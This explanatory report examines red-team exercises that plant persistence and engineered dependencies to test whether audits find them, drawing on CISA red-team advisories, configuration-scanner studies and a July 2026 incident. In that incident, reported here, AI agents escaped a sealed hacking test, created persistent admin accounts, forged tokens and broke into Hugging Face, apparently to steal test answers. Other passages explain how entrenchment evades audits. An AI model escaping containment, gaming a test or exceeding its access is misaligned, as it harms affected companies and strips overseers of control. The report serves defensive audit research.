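# Red-team exercises that plant entrenchment to test whether audits find it

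## What is planted, and how an audit is scored

A red-team exercise is a staged attack that an organisation permits on its own systems. The red team attacks or tampers, and the blue team defends or investigates. In the exercises covered here, the red team hides something hard to remove, called a plant, and records what it hid. Auditors who don't know the answer then look for it. The audit can be scored because there is a record of what was hidden.

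The red team plants a form of entrenchment, which means making a system, or an actor's place in it, hard to remove. The actor may be an intruder, an employee, a supplier or an AI agent, which is a program that uses a language model to carry out long tasks by operating other software. Entrenchment has two parts, persistence and engineered dependencies, and an audit that is good at finding one may be poor at finding the other.

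### Persistence and engineered dependencies

Persistence is access or code that survives restarts, password changes and partial clean-up. A common example is a second administrator account, created by someone who already has administrator rights. If the company later learns that this person misused the first account, changes its password and closes the case, the second account still works.

An engineered dependency is a link created on purpose so that removing one component breaks something that people need. Suppose a company lets an AI agent run a scheduler, a program that starts other jobs at set times. The billing service used to start its nightly run by itself, but the agent now routes that run through its scheduler. The operators can still switch the scheduler off whenever they want, but the invoices stop if they do.

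A configuration audit checks recorded or running settings against a policy, a record of approved changes, or a baseline, which is a trusted description of how the system should be. This works well for the extra account, which does not appear in the baseline, last quarter's list of administrators. The billing link is harder to catch because policy may permit every value in it, and if a manager approved the change, it is in the record too. The problem appears only when the scheduler stops, which a list of settings does not show. To find it, auditors need a map of which service calls which, or a removal test, in which they try to remove the component while keeping the service running and record what that takes.

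Most dependencies of this kind are unplanned. Software engineers use the term "technical debt" for the extra work that design shortcuts cause later. Hydari, Iqbal and Ramasubbu (2026), in *Governing Technical Debt in Agentic AI Systems*, apply the idea to agents, where they say debt builds up when teams patch together prompts, memory, tool connections and control rules faster than anyone can test them. One of the three observed this in an insurance workflow, where separate agents for car, home and life policies worked one after another. The design was logical and it ran, but each handoff added a place where the workflow could fail, and changing one step could mean retesting the whole chain. The case is a single observation without measurements, but it describes a system that became hard to change without anyone intending it.

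In *From AI Technical Debt to Agentic Technical Debt*, Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026) take 31 kinds of debt known from earlier AI systems and work out in theory how each would appear among agents that share tools and memory. They argue that the debt spreads beyond a single module and appears as coordination failures, or as errors that cascade from one agent to the next. An auditor may therefore find that the component that is hard to remove and the service that would break without it belong to different teams.

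Dependence alone is not entrenchment in any worrying sense. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make this point on a far larger scale in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, where they say that people who delegate decisions may still keep the power to decide and the option of a replacement. A company that can restart billing by hand within an hour depends only lightly on the scheduler. Because removing a system can be more or less difficult, an exercise has to measure how difficult it is.

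### What OpenAI's agents left behind in July 2026

This question matters now because AI agents have already left behind ways to keep their access to working infrastructure. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models escaped the sealed environment of an internal hacking test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The research institute METR found that roughly 700 agents took part, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

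The best-documented case of persistence was in OpenAI's own systems. According to the company's technical report on the incident, agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory, the server from which OpenAI's test machines fetched software packages. One agent created a persistent user there in late June, before the break-in at Hugging Face, and others installed plug-ins that let them run commands. Responders found the user and the plug-ins on 5 July, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials.

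A second episode, on 19 July, poses a harder problem for auditors. Agents running on a different internal model found key material and code for forging login tokens, which earlier activity had left in a readable part of Artifactory's storage. They used these to create a new administrator token. OpenAI notes that agents that can do this do not need to maintain an implant. Even a complete list of accounts would not have shown the risk.

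Removal took a lot of work. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders deleted 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages. They then began to rebuild the whole compromised cluster, along with its database and storage.

Hugging Face also had to clear persistence from its systems. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a blog post by the IT company noze, summarises Hugging Face's own account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). It says the agents built a fleet of self-restarting processes on eleven machines and spent part of the last day on persistence and cleaning up. According to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, Hugging Face removed the intruders, rebuilt the affected infrastructure and replaced the stolen credentials.

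Neither OpenAI's chronology nor noze's summary describes an engineered dependency or shows agents that wanted to stay for its own sake. Hugging Face believes the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat on the test by stealing its solutions, according to a statement in The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The incident is evidence that agents can and do leave persistence behind while pursuing something else, but it provides no evidence about engineered dependencies.

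### Why a setting does not reveal intent

The same incident involved a configuration error that a red team might have planted. A provisioning error had placed a shared connector's account in the group with full rights, so on 11 July a single stolen credential for that account gave the agents administrator rights over several of Hugging Face's internal clusters. An auditor who read that line of configuration a month earlier could not have told from the line alone whether someone had made a mistake or had prepared a way in. noze treats it as an ordinary misconfiguration, of a kind that goes unnoticed in many installations.

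The difficulty remains when the actor is known to be hostile. Analysts who wrote about the intrusion for SC Media, in what looks like a sponsored post, retrieved 510 files that the agents had stored in two public repositories. The files included evidence of a change to a container image (a packaged program ready to run), but the analysts could not determine the purpose of the change. They also found tools for searching backups and listing everything in a cloud account, well beyond what a search for test answers needs. They conclude that nothing in the files distinguishes this toolkit from that of an attacker with much broader aims.

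OpenAI's investigators could explain why agents had substituted an image in OpenAI's own systems. By their account, the agent did this so that its test target would load the false image, letting the agent run commands there and complete the task. They based this explanation on a reconstruction of what the agents did and in what order, which the image alone would not have shown.

The billing link, a setting that sends billing through the agent's scheduler, is identical whether the agent added it to make itself indispensable or an engineer added it to save an afternoon's work. Evidence of intent comes from who asked for the change, what reason they gave, whether they turned down a simpler design, and, for an AI agent, the log of its actions. In an exercise, the red team states its intent in writing, so auditors should not lose marks for failing to call a plant deliberate. Their task is to find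 the link and establish what removing it would disrupt, and both matter just as much when the link is accidental.

### The parts of an exercise

An exercise that yields a score needs five things.

- A red team, human or AI, that places the plants within limits the system's owner has agreed to.
- A blue team that audits the systems without knowing which of them contain a plant.
- A neutral referee, who fixes in advance what counts as finding a plant, decides the doubtful cases and can stop the exercise if a real service is in danger.
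- A record of plants, complete before the audit begins, that gives the kind and place of each plant and what ought to break when someone removes it.
- Clean controls, meaning systems without a plant that the blue team audits in exactly the same way.

The red team keeps a record of what it planted, which responders to a real incident don't have. OpenAI's responders deleted 22 administrator accounts, but they had to reconstruct the total themselves to know whether that was all of them. The record also protects the owner, because the red team works through it afterwards to remove everything it planted.

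Clean controls keep a blue team from getting a perfect score by flagging every system. "Clean" can only mean free of plants, because a working system may well contain a genuine fault like the one in Hugging Face's connector, and a good auditor will report it. Counting that report as a false alarm would penalize useful work, but if the referee counts it as a success, the score no longer measures how well auditors find plants. The referee should count such discoveries separately and settle this rule before the exercise starts.

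### Four measures

Sensitivity, or the detection rate, is the share of plants that the audit finds. If the record lists 20 plants and the blue team finds 16, sensitivity is 80%. With so few plants, a single lucky find raises the figure by five points. The investigation at Hugging Face is a rough real-world parallel. According to noze, a simple scan of the logs recovered only a quarter of the secrets that investigators recovered once they applied the agents' own encoding key. Nobody could have known that the scan's sensitivity was only 25% until there was a better method to compare it with.

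The false positive rate is the share of clean systems that the audit wrongly flags. Five flags among 100 clean controls make 5%.

These two figures depend on how suspicious an auditor must be before raising a flag. Some exercises therefore collect a suspicion score for every case and compute the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a tampered case gets a higher score than a clean one. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. If three tampered systems score 9, 6 and 4, and three clean ones score 5, 3 and 2, the tampered system scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs (the exception is 4 against 5), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. An auditor who flags every score from 4 upwards finds all three plants but also accuses one clean system. With a threshold of 6, the auditor accuses no clean systems but misses one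 plant. The AUROC is the same in both cases, so an organisation cannot work out from a good AUROC how many false alarms it will have to investigate.

Prevalence is the share of audited systems that contain a plant. The chance that a flagged system really contains one depends on prevalence. The red team sets prevalence in an exercise, but outside exercises it is unknown and probably low.

Suppose an audit with 80% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate covers 10,000 systems, and 1% of them (the prevalence) contain one plant each while the rest contain none. The audit flags 80 of the 100 systems with a plant and 495 of the 9,900 clean ones, so about 14% of the 575 flagged systems contain a plant. In general, with sensitivity *s*, false positive rate *f* and prevalence *p*, the share of flagged systems that contain a plant is *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

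The table starts from this case and changes one figure at a time.

| Prevalence | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Flagged systems that contain a plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 5% | 14% |
| 1% | 100% | 5% | 17% |
| 1% | 80% | 1% | 45% |
| 10% | 80% | 5% | 64% |
| 50% | 80% | 5% | 94% |

When plants are rare, reducing false alarms greatly raises the share of flags that are confirmed, while perfect sensitivity hardly changes it. The last row shows that an exercise with many plants can overstate how reliable flags would be when plants are rare. A red team that tampers with half the systems, which is convenient because it yields more data, will see 94% of flags confirmed. If only one system in a hundred contained a plant, the same auditors would see 14% confirmed, even if their skill and attention stayed the same.

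A second audit of the flagged systems would raise the 14% to about 72% if its errors were independent of the first audit's. Two audits that use the same baseline will tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain is likely to be smaller. Requiring both audits to flag a system also lowers overall sensitivity from 80% to 64%. These calculations all assume that sensitivity stays constant, but an adversary who knows the audit procedure will try to choose a plant that lowers it.

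Finally, a correct flag may be of little use if it doesn't identify the plant, which means naming it specifically enough to fix it. In OpenAI's chronology, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June about unusual scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to agents that were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other machines, and advised that there was no need to stop the test. They found the persistent user eight days later, after the server had failed under the load. The alert therefore counts as a detection but not as an identification. The difference matters even more for engineered dependencies, because an auditor who only suspects the scheduler cannot tell the operators what to rebuild before they switch it off.

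### What nobody has tested

A limited search found no published exercise that plants engineered dependencies in a working system and then scores a configuration audit on whether it finds them. How often such an audit would succeed is therefore unknown. The closest published cases each address part of the question.

Red teams from CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, have worked inside the live networks of infrastructure operators, and their results bear on whether defenders notice persistence. Defects planted in cloud configuration files test how well settings are checked, though a defective setting is simpler than a dependency between services. Flaws planted in source code show how often human reviewers find a fault that is certain to be there. Alterations in compiled programs and chips extend this test to finished products, which are harder to read. In 2026 Redwood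 Research, an AI safety organisation, ran a game with deliberately corrupted research projects, which bears on the gap between suspecting a problem and identifying it. There are no figures for what it takes to remove a dependency from a running service.

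## CISA's red teams inside the networks of infrastructure operators

CISA's red teams break into working networks and try to stay there for months, while most of the staff don't know about the test. The red team knows which machines it controls and how it keeps that control, so it can say afterwards what the defenders missed. Four CISA advisories, published between 2023 and 2026, describe such tests at five organisations.

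### Hiding first, then trying to get caught

An assessment usually has two phases. In the first, the red team tries to get in, keep its access, avoid detection and reach the systems that the organisation considers most sensitive. In the second, it tries to provoke a response by working through a list of measurable events, actions that defenders ought to notice, such as locking several administrators out of their accounts or sending a gigabyte of mock confidential data to an outside machine. CISA lists what the organisation did about each event.

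The second phase helps to interpret the first. A red team may stay hidden for two months because it is unusually skilled or because nobody is watching. If the defenders also miss an action designed to attract attention, they were probably not watching.

A few employees, called trusted agents, know about the test. They choose targets, and when defenders find something suspicious, they can ask the trusted agents whether it belongs to the red team. CISA calls this deconfliction. If the red team hears of no such questions for months, it has fairly good evidence that nobody has found it.

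CISA (2023) reports on a three-month test in 2022 at a large infrastructure operator with sites across the United States. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, published in November 2024, covers a test of about three months at another operator (the 2024 operator). Both operators had asked CISA to test them. CISA is allowed to look for weaknesses in federal systems without the agency's permission, and in early 2023 it began an exercise called SILENTSHIELD at a large federal agency without notice. That exercise ran for about eight months.

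SILENTSHIELD has no scored list of events. After the red team reached its first goals, it imitated less sophisticated attackers to draw attention. After five months it told the agency's security team about the exercise, and the two teams spent the remaining three months improving the agency's defences together.

### What the red teams kept

At the multi-site operator, the red team installed programs that connected to its own servers. It put one on the workstation of an employee it had tricked by email. It then took over the domain controller, the server that checks logins across a Windows network, and installed more programs at three other sites. Nobody asked the trusted agents about any of this during the first phase. A login prompt that required a second form of identification kept the red team out of one of its two target systems, and the team ran out of time before it could reach the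 other.

This operator regularly ran its own penetration tests, and the red team found no easy way in among more than three million internet addresses.

The most durable access at this operator relied on a signing key rather than a hidden program. When a user logs in to a Windows network, the network issues a ticket signed with a key that belongs to a built-in account called krbtgt. Anyone who steals the key can issue valid tickets for other accounts. At one site the operator had not changed this account's password for more than a decade, and CISA warns that a thief could keep using the key for years. The forged administrator token at OpenAI worked in a similar way.

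To remove this kind of access, administrators have to change the password twice, waiting longer than a ticket's lifetime (ten hours by default) between the changes. If they do it carelessly, they may break the whole organisation's login system. An auditor can't see from the settings that somebody has stolen the key, but can see how old the password is.

The red team at the federal agency kept its access through scheduled tasks, Windows services and private keys for logging in to servers remotely. The keys would have worked even after the agency changed its passwords. CISA describes the team as undetected throughout the first phase, but its account includes several times when a tool or a person noticed something. Endpoint software, which watches individual machines for hostile programs, quarantined several of the red team's tools, including the first one it sent by email. Staff did not always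 read those alerts. System administrators investigated odd network behaviour for weeks without the security team knowing. One afternoon, a faulty implant sent out 8 gigabytes of continuous traffic, and none of the agency's tools classified it as unusual.

At the 2024 operator, the red team gained persistence on four Linux servers within a week, using a different method on each. The methods included altering scripts that the machines ran on a schedule or when a network connection came up. Defenders eventually found a back door in a login script, and records of network traffic helped them trace the red team's persistence and its movement between machines. They never found what it had left on a group of older machines that had no endpoint software, where the red team stayed for several months.

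The red team entered this network through an existing web shell, a file on a web server that lets an outsider run commands. The operator's security staff had reported the server's vulnerability to management, which accepted the risk. The staff then set up a programme that invited outsiders to report flaws, and a participant exploited this one. The defenders did not know about the web shell and later took it for a leftover from that programme. Though a friendly test had left it behind, the web shell was real persistence, and it gave the red team free access to the server.

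### Thirteen events, two operators

CISA ran 13 measurable events at each of the two operators. The lists are almost the same, which allows a comparison.

| Event | Multi-site operator, 2022 | 2024 operator |
|---|---|---|
| Scan for open connections inside the network | None | No report of the scan itself |
| Listing all users and computers in the domain | Someone stopped the process, isolated the machine and sent it for forensics | Defenders identified the tool and blocked one of the red team's addresses for a time |
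| Sending out 1 GB of mock sensitive data | None | A filter probably stopped the first attempt; the second succeeded, and a block followed hours later |
| Unencrypted traffic from a workstation to an outside machine | None | The operator blocked the traffic but apparently did not identify the workstation |
| Locking out administrators | None | No active response; the accounts reopened within minutes |
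| New local administrator on a workstation | None | An automatic control removed the rights but left the account |
| New local administrator on a server | None | An automatic control removed the rights but left the account |
| New administrator for the whole domain | None | The alert existed, but someone had switched it off |
| Moving from one workstation to another | None | None |
| Moving from a workstation to the domain controller | None | None |
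| Unencrypted traffic from the domain controller to an outside machine | None | None |
| Well-known malicious file on the domain controller | Antivirus removed the file | Endpoint software removed the file |
| Simulated ransomware | Four users reported it | Two of nine users reported it, and staff identified every affected machine |

The multi-site operator reacted to 3 of 13 events (23%). CISA states in its summary that the operator detected nothing, even when the team tried to trigger a response. That is inconsistent with the isolated machine, and CISA later writes more carefully that "most" of the events failed to provoke a response.

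The result for the 2024 operator depends on the scoring rule. CISA lists some reaction to ten events, or 77% of the total. For one of these, the port scan, the listed reaction concerned a different tool. Another, the new domain administrator, produced an alert only after the red team had pointed out the lapse and repeated the event. In four more cases, an automatic control acted and no person followed up. People seem to have responded to the remaining four events, or 31% of the total. On the same strict count, the multi-site operator responded to two events, or 15%.

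A referee who had set the rule in advance would have settled this. CISA notes that its red team at the 2024 operator could not fully see how the organisation responded and had no referee, which CISA calls a white team, to help judge. With 13 events, each one accounts for almost eight percentage points.

The new administrator accounts are the closest these tests come to simply planting a second account. The red team created three at each operator, and no person noticed any of the six on the first attempt. Automatic controls at the 2024 operator removed the rights of the two local accounts, but a control that does this without alerting anyone leaves the intruder in place.

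The simulated ransomware showed that ordinary users are an unreliable source of reports. Of the nine users at the 2024 operator, five probably restarted their computers, and one kept closing the program and went on working.

### Why one security team acted within minutes

In August 2026 CISA reported on two tests that come closer to a controlled comparison. WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), a summary for the water sector, says CISA tested a government services body and a water utility at the same time, using nearly identical methods.

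According to eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026), three employees of the water utility clicked malicious links. Each click triggered a medium-severity alert, and security staff disconnected the three workstations from the network after about 10, 2 and 20 minutes, which cut off the red team's access. To continue the test, the utility's IT staff ran the red team's program on a designated internal machine, an approach known as assumed breach.

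At the government body, the red team found a web application with default passwords and used it to send phishing emails from an internal address. The team gained control of four workstations. The endpoint software raised alerts here too, but the intrusion largely continued.

Press accounts differ on how complete this failure was. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) reports that nobody responded and that the red team read the security team's email to find out whether anyone had noticed. Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, writes that one organisation did not know until CISA told it. eWeek says only that the defenders did not respond effectively. IT Pro's *The perfect SOC* describes how the security team closed an alert as a false positive after nobody could work out who owned the server, so at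 least one person did look at it.

CISA attributes the failure to act on that alert partly to a flood of unimportant alerts and partly to the separation between the security team and the people who ran the systems. Someone who doesn't know who owns a server can't ask whether the activity on it is normal. Crystal Morin of Sysdig, a security company, told IT Pro that the water utility had the right approach to baselines and triage and knew what good behaviour looked like. She also said that the difference had nothing to do with tools or maturity, but two cases can't establish that. The initial attacks were not exactly the same, because the red team's phishing emails came from an internal address at the government body. Still, both organisations received alerts, and only the water utility acted on them promptly.

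False alarms waste time. At the government body they also lowered sensitivity, because staff who see a great many false alarms stop looking closely at the true ones. An estimate that holds sensitivity constant may therefore be too optimistic when there are hundreds of flags.

The water utility reacted quickly, but this did not protect it for long once the test resumed. The red team found a password stored in readable form for a service account, which is an account that programs use. The account had far more rights than it needed, and the red team used it to take over the utility's domain. By the end, the red team controlled the domains of both organisations and had reached sensitive systems in each.

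### What survived a partial clean-up

The case of the 2024 operator is the fullest record of defenders trying to remove a red team that was still active. CISA prompted this effort by formally reporting the weakness that the red team had used. The defenders took the affected website off the public internet but left the server running. A week later they found that someone had used the web shell to enter the internal network, and declared an incident. Over several weeks they cut off much of the red team's access, until it had implants on only four machines. The red team had to spend considerable time strengthening its access, but it still reached some of the sensitive systems.

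The trusted agents and the red team then agreed that the defenders should stop blocking and only report what they saw, so it is unknown whether the defenders would have found the last four implants. CISA doesn't say how many implants there were at the start, so the share that survived can't be calculated.

The federal agency never really began even a partial clean-up. The red team watched system administrators search for its files and record its traffic, then reinstalled its persistence in a different place. The security staff later found one of its programs and wrote detection rules from it. Rules built from one planted program tend to find copies of that program, and these found several similar ones but missed the six other families of tools that the red team was using.

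Intruders can keep their access to cloud services after defenders have cleaned the compromised machines. A user who logs in to a cloud service receives tokens, which let the session continue without a new login. Expert Insights' *CISA Red Team Reached Two Cloud Tenants Despite Very Different SOC Maturity* reports that neither organisation in the 2026 advisory had mature procedures for finding and revoking stolen tokens, so cloud access remained available after defenders had contained the intrusion elsewhere. The water utility could isolate a workstation in two minutes, but isolation alone would not cancel a token already copied from it.

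Two of the organisations also found that removing an intruder could disrupt their operations. At the 2024 operator, the red team controlled a server that administrators used to manage many other machines and that held a key to six sensitive systems. The defenders detected this because someone was using the key at times and for durations that were unusual compared with a baseline. In a real intrusion they would have had to shut the server down, which CISA expects would have stopped hundreds of systems. The trusted agents confirmed that the activity was the red team's, and the server stayed on.

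The operator, not the red team, had created this dependency for its own purposes, and anyone who took over the server benefited from it. An intruder can become hard to remove just by occupying a component whose shutdown would disrupt operations. CISA's figure is an estimate of what a shutdown would have disrupted, and only a removal test could have checked it.

The federal agency had a milder version of the same problem. It could not take affected servers offline to copy their disks because it had no procedure for doing so without disrupting its work. After the exercise, it decommissioned and rebuilt whole clusters of servers, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did after the intrusion of July 2026. Rebuilding a server removes anything planted on it, even if nobody found it, but stolen keys still work until someone replaces them. The agency also removed remote login keys and changed passwords in the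 part of the network the red team entered first.

### What a configuration audit might have found

These tests mainly measure whether somebody notices an action and responds to it. A periodic configuration audit looks at what is in place on a particular day. Nobody at either operator noticed the new domain administrators when they first appeared, but a comparison with a baseline would probably have exposed them if they were still there.

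The water utility's case suggests that an organisation can be good at responding to an intrusion and weak at finding its own vulnerabilities. Its staff reacted within minutes, yet it had left a password in the open and given an account excessive rights. eWeek notes that the red team used no previously unknown software flaw in either organisation and that security teams could have audited these weaknesses directly. In the older tests, both operators also had machines (52 at one and 42 at the other) set to store the login tickets of everyone who connected to them, and the red team used this setting both times to take over the domain. A rule-based scanner can look for such a setting.

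All of these were the operators' own faults, however, and they were there before the red team arrived. Correcting them would have made the intrusion harder but would not have shown where the red team was once it got in. A stolen key or token is valid, so it looks the same as one held by its owner. An audit also misses changes that are reversed before the auditor arrives. At the federal agency, the red team added firewall exceptions and later removed them, and the monitoring software registered neither change. A quarterly check of the firewall's settings could have found the exceptions only if it had taken place while they were there.

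CISA did not have any of these networks audited by people unaware of what the red team had done, so the exercises did not measure how often an audit would detect it. None of the red teams planted an engineered dependency.

The false positive rate is also unknown, because there were no clean controls. The water utility's staff correctly isolated three infected workstations because of medium-severity alerts. If they isolate every workstation with such an alert, each week they may be cutting off many employees whose workstations are clean.

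Five organisations are also a very small sample. The headline of Starks (2026), *Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt simulated*, is based on one organisation from each sector. The two operators in the earlier advisories asked to be tested, so they may have been more confident than most, or more worried. SILENTSHIELD avoids this self-selection, but it covers one agency. Some of the detections also had help. The 2024 operator started its hunt after an official warning from CISA, and without that warning the red team might have kept much more than four implants.

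Practice may also distort the results. Defenders at the federal agency were used to catching their internal red team, which relied on particular techniques, but CISA found that a team using different techniques got past nearly all their detections. An organisation that repeats an exercise with the same kinds of plant may therefore improve its score while remaining poor at finding new kinds.

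## Defects planted in cloud configuration files

CISA's red teams worked inside live networks, but researchers who test configuration audits mainly use cloud configuration files, which they can copy, alter and scan by the hundred without touching a live system. The clearest case of planting is *TerraProbe* (Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas, June 2026), which used 28 small configurations with one known security flaw placed in each. The researchers told language models where each flaw was and asked them to repair it, so the study measures what happens after an audit has raised a warning. Other studies measure how often audits find flaws, but they do not score the audits against a record of planted flaws.

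### Infrastructure as code

A company that rents computing from a cloud provider needs servers, networks, storage and accounts with rights to use them. Engineers can set these up by hand on the provider's website. With infrastructure as code, they describe what should exist in text files, and a tool creates it. Terraform is the most widely used tool for describing cloud resources. Ansible and Puppet are mostly used to configure the software on existing machines. A module is a set of Terraform files that describes one part of a system.

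A module might declare a storage area, keep it private and give the billing service the right to read it. When an engineer runs Terraform, it compares the files with what exists and prints a plan listing everything it would create, change or delete. Once the engineer approves the plan, Terraform carries it out. If someone later edits the file to make the storage public, the next run makes it public.

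Cloud configuration files help auditors because they record the intended settings as text, usually with a history of who changed which line. But one bad line affects every system built from the file. *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?* (Firouzi, Bhatt and Ghafari, 2026) cites earlier research that found at least one security weakness in 75% of such files, with some weaknesses remaining for up to 98 months. A red team will therefore have trouble finding files without existing faults to use as controls.

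### Three kinds of configuration audit

A scanner reads a configuration file, picks out each resource and compares its settings with the rules for that type of resource. Checkov, a free scanner, has a long list of such rules. One forbids a security group (a set of firewall rules in Amazon's cloud) from accepting remote logins from the whole internet, and another requires every security group to have a description. The same method works on running systems. For example, the AWS rule *vpc-flow-logs-enabled* periodically checks whether every private network in an account records its traffic. Scans take little computing power, and the same file always gives the same result. But a scanner only applies rules that somebody has already written, and any text will satisfy a rule that requires a description.

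**Comparing the running system with its declared state.** The auditor reads the actual settings from the cloud provider, compares them with the configuration files and lists every difference, which engineers call drift. Someone then has to trace each difference to an approved change or treat it as suspicious. This exposes whatever someone added by hand, such as an extra administrator account. It cannot expose a defect planted in the files, because the running system then matches them. To find one, the auditor needs an original copy of the files that is known to be good. Terraform also compares only the resources it manages, so the auditor needs a separate inventory of everything else in the account. Figures for this kind of audit are scarce. Alsaid and colleagues cite an earlier system of AI agents that detected 96.8% of drift in controlled scenarios.

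**Reviewing changes.** An engineer proposes an edit and gives a reason. The reviewer compares the old and new lines, checks whether the edit does what the engineer says it does, and approves or rejects it. A language model can review changes the same way, or read a whole file without its history. Unlike the other two methods, this one lets reviewers question the purpose of a change, but it only works if they pay attention. Checkov has a rule that a code repository must require two approving reviews, but no scanner can tell whether either reviewer read the change.

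### How often audits find known flaws

Three recent studies report detection figures. For a master's thesis at the University of Turku, *A Comparative Study of Rule-Based and LLM-Based IaC Security Misconfiguration Detection*, Bin Bari (2026) tested three scanners and four language models on 56 collections of Terraform files. The collections contained 86 labelled flaws in eight categories, including public storage, missing encryption and excessive rights. Bin Bari tested each language model twice, once with instructions alone and once with similar labelled examples.

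Firouzi and colleagues gave 430 Ansible and Puppet scripts from GitHub to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Human reviewers had found a flaw in 341 of the scripts and none in the other 89. The researchers used two prompts, a general request for a security analysis and a guided version that set out the steps.

In *Detection of Security Smells in IaC Scripts*, War, Rawass and colleagues (2025) trained two smaller language models for this task and tested them on 307 Ansible and 196 Puppet snippets.

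| Auditor | Files tested | Flaws found | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| tfsec (scanner) | Terraform, 86 flaws | 79 (92%) | 49% |
| Checkov (scanner) | Terraform, 86 flaws | 75 (87%) | 39% |
| Terrascan (scanner) | Terraform, 86 flaws | 45 (52%) | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with examples | Terraform, 86 flaws | 82 (95%) | 41% |
| GPT 5.1, instructions only | Terraform, 86 flaws | 44 (51%) | 32% |
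| GPT 5.1, with examples | Terraform, 86 flaws | 74 (86%) | 31% |
| GPT-4o, general prompt | Ansible and Puppet, 341 flawed scripts | 145 (43%) | 86% and 98% |
| GPT-4o, guided prompt | Ansible and Puppet, 341 flawed scripts | about 90% | 84% and 96% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, general prompt | Ansible and Puppet, 341 flawed scripts | 177 (52%) | 86% and 99% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, guided prompt | Ansible and Puppet, 341 flawed scripts | about two-thirds | 75% and 95% |
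| Specially trained model | Ansible, 307 snippets | 88% | 92% |
| Specially trained model | Puppet, 196 snippets | 75% | 87% |

The last column depends heavily on how common flaws are in the files tested, so it can't be compared between studies. Almost four in five of the GitHub scripts had a flaw, so even a careless auditor's flags would mostly be correct. In the Turku thesis, each collection of files was judged in eight categories, and about 19% of the 448 judgments concerned a real flaw. The thesis reports false positive rates of 22% for tfsec, 21% for Terrascan and 33% for Checkov. If only 1% of judgments concerned a real flaw, tfsec would still find the same share of flaws, but about 4% of its flags would be correct, compared with 49% in the test.

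The labels also favour tfsec because they come from a public dataset whose makers scanned the files with tfsec and had a person check the results. If tfsec has no rule for a certain flaw, that flaw is probably missing from the labels, and a language model that reports it is marked as raising a false alarm. Bin Bari describes an older case in which the choice of judge mattered even more. The developers of a scanner called SLIC found that 99% of its warnings were correct, but the figure fell to 28% when other researchers asked the code's owners to judge the warnings. A red team can use its record to settle such disputes about the flaws it planted, but not about everything else that auditors report.

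Giving the models examples to consult affected them differently. GPT 5.1 found 30 more flaws, but its false alarms rose from about 93 to about 162 (calculated from its share of correct flags). OpenAI's smaller o4-mini found 53 flaws with examples and 65 without. An organisation that changes its auditing model's prompt therefore has to measure the model's performance again.

A model can also score well on average and still do poorly in the category that matters most for entrenchment. About nine-tenths of GPT-4o's improvement with the guided prompt came from two categories: passwords or keys written into the code, and comments that mark unfinished work. The guided prompt told the model to check comments, but few red teams would mark a plant with such a comment. The category closest to planted persistence is "admin by default", in which a script grants administrator rights unnecessarily. Of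 the nine cases, GPT-4o found four with the general prompt and three with the guided one, while Gemini found eight and four. In the Ansible scripts, GPT-4o with the guided prompt found one of five cases and raised 14 false alarms in that category. Nine cases are too few for a reliable rate, but they show that a good overall score is weak evidence that a model will find this kind of flaw.

Firouzi and colleagues also describe a single exchange in which ChatGPT wrote an Ansible script on request with a built-in "superadmin" user and a fixed password. When they asked it about the script's security, it overlooked the administrator rights.

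The models' accuracy also depended on the context around a flaw. When War and colleagues removed the comments and task descriptions from the test snippets for their trained Ansible model, the share of its flags that were correct fell from 92% to 46%, and the share of flaws it found fell from 88% to 79%. When they cut the Puppet snippets down to a few lines around the flaw, the Puppet model found 97% of flaws instead of 75%, but only 55% of its flags were correct, down from 87%. Comments and descriptions evidently help a model recognise harmless code. The person who writes the code normally writes these too, so in an exercise the red team would write some of them.

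The same study reports results for four general-purpose language models. The prompt showed each model the flawed version beside the corrected one, which auditors seldom have, and labelled both. The results are therefore not detection rates in the usual sense.

A scanner or a human reviewer had already recognised all these flaws. The counts leave out flaws that everyone overlooked, so the true detection rates could be lower. Some files in the Turku thesis are insecure on purpose, but the labels still come from a scan and a human check. A record of planted flaws would solve this problem, but a limited search found no newer test that scores auditors of cloud configurations against one.

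### When the warning disappears and the flaw stays

*TerraProbe* covers the next step, responding to a warning. Its test set consists of the 28 modules with a planted flaw and 68 real modules from public GitHub repositories. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (the study's primary model), GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet repaired the modules. These models were already old when the study appeared in June 2026. The Turku thesis, finished a month earlier, used Claude Sonnet 4.6.

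Each model received the whole file and the text of one Checkov warning, with instructions to fix that problem and change nothing else. It had one attempt. Alsaid and colleagues then applied five checks to each of the 96 repairs per model. The results for the primary model were as follows.

| Check | Repairs that passed, out of 96 |
|---|---|
| The targeted warning is gone | 80 (83.3%) |
| A full scan gives no warnings at all | 10 (10.4%) |
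| Terraform accepts the structure of the file | 87 (90.6%) |
| Terraform can produce a plan | 38 (39.6%) |
| The new plan can be compared with the plan from before the repair | 37 (38.5%) |

The researchers never carried out any of the plans, so the test did not touch a live system. A repair could also fail one check and pass a later one.

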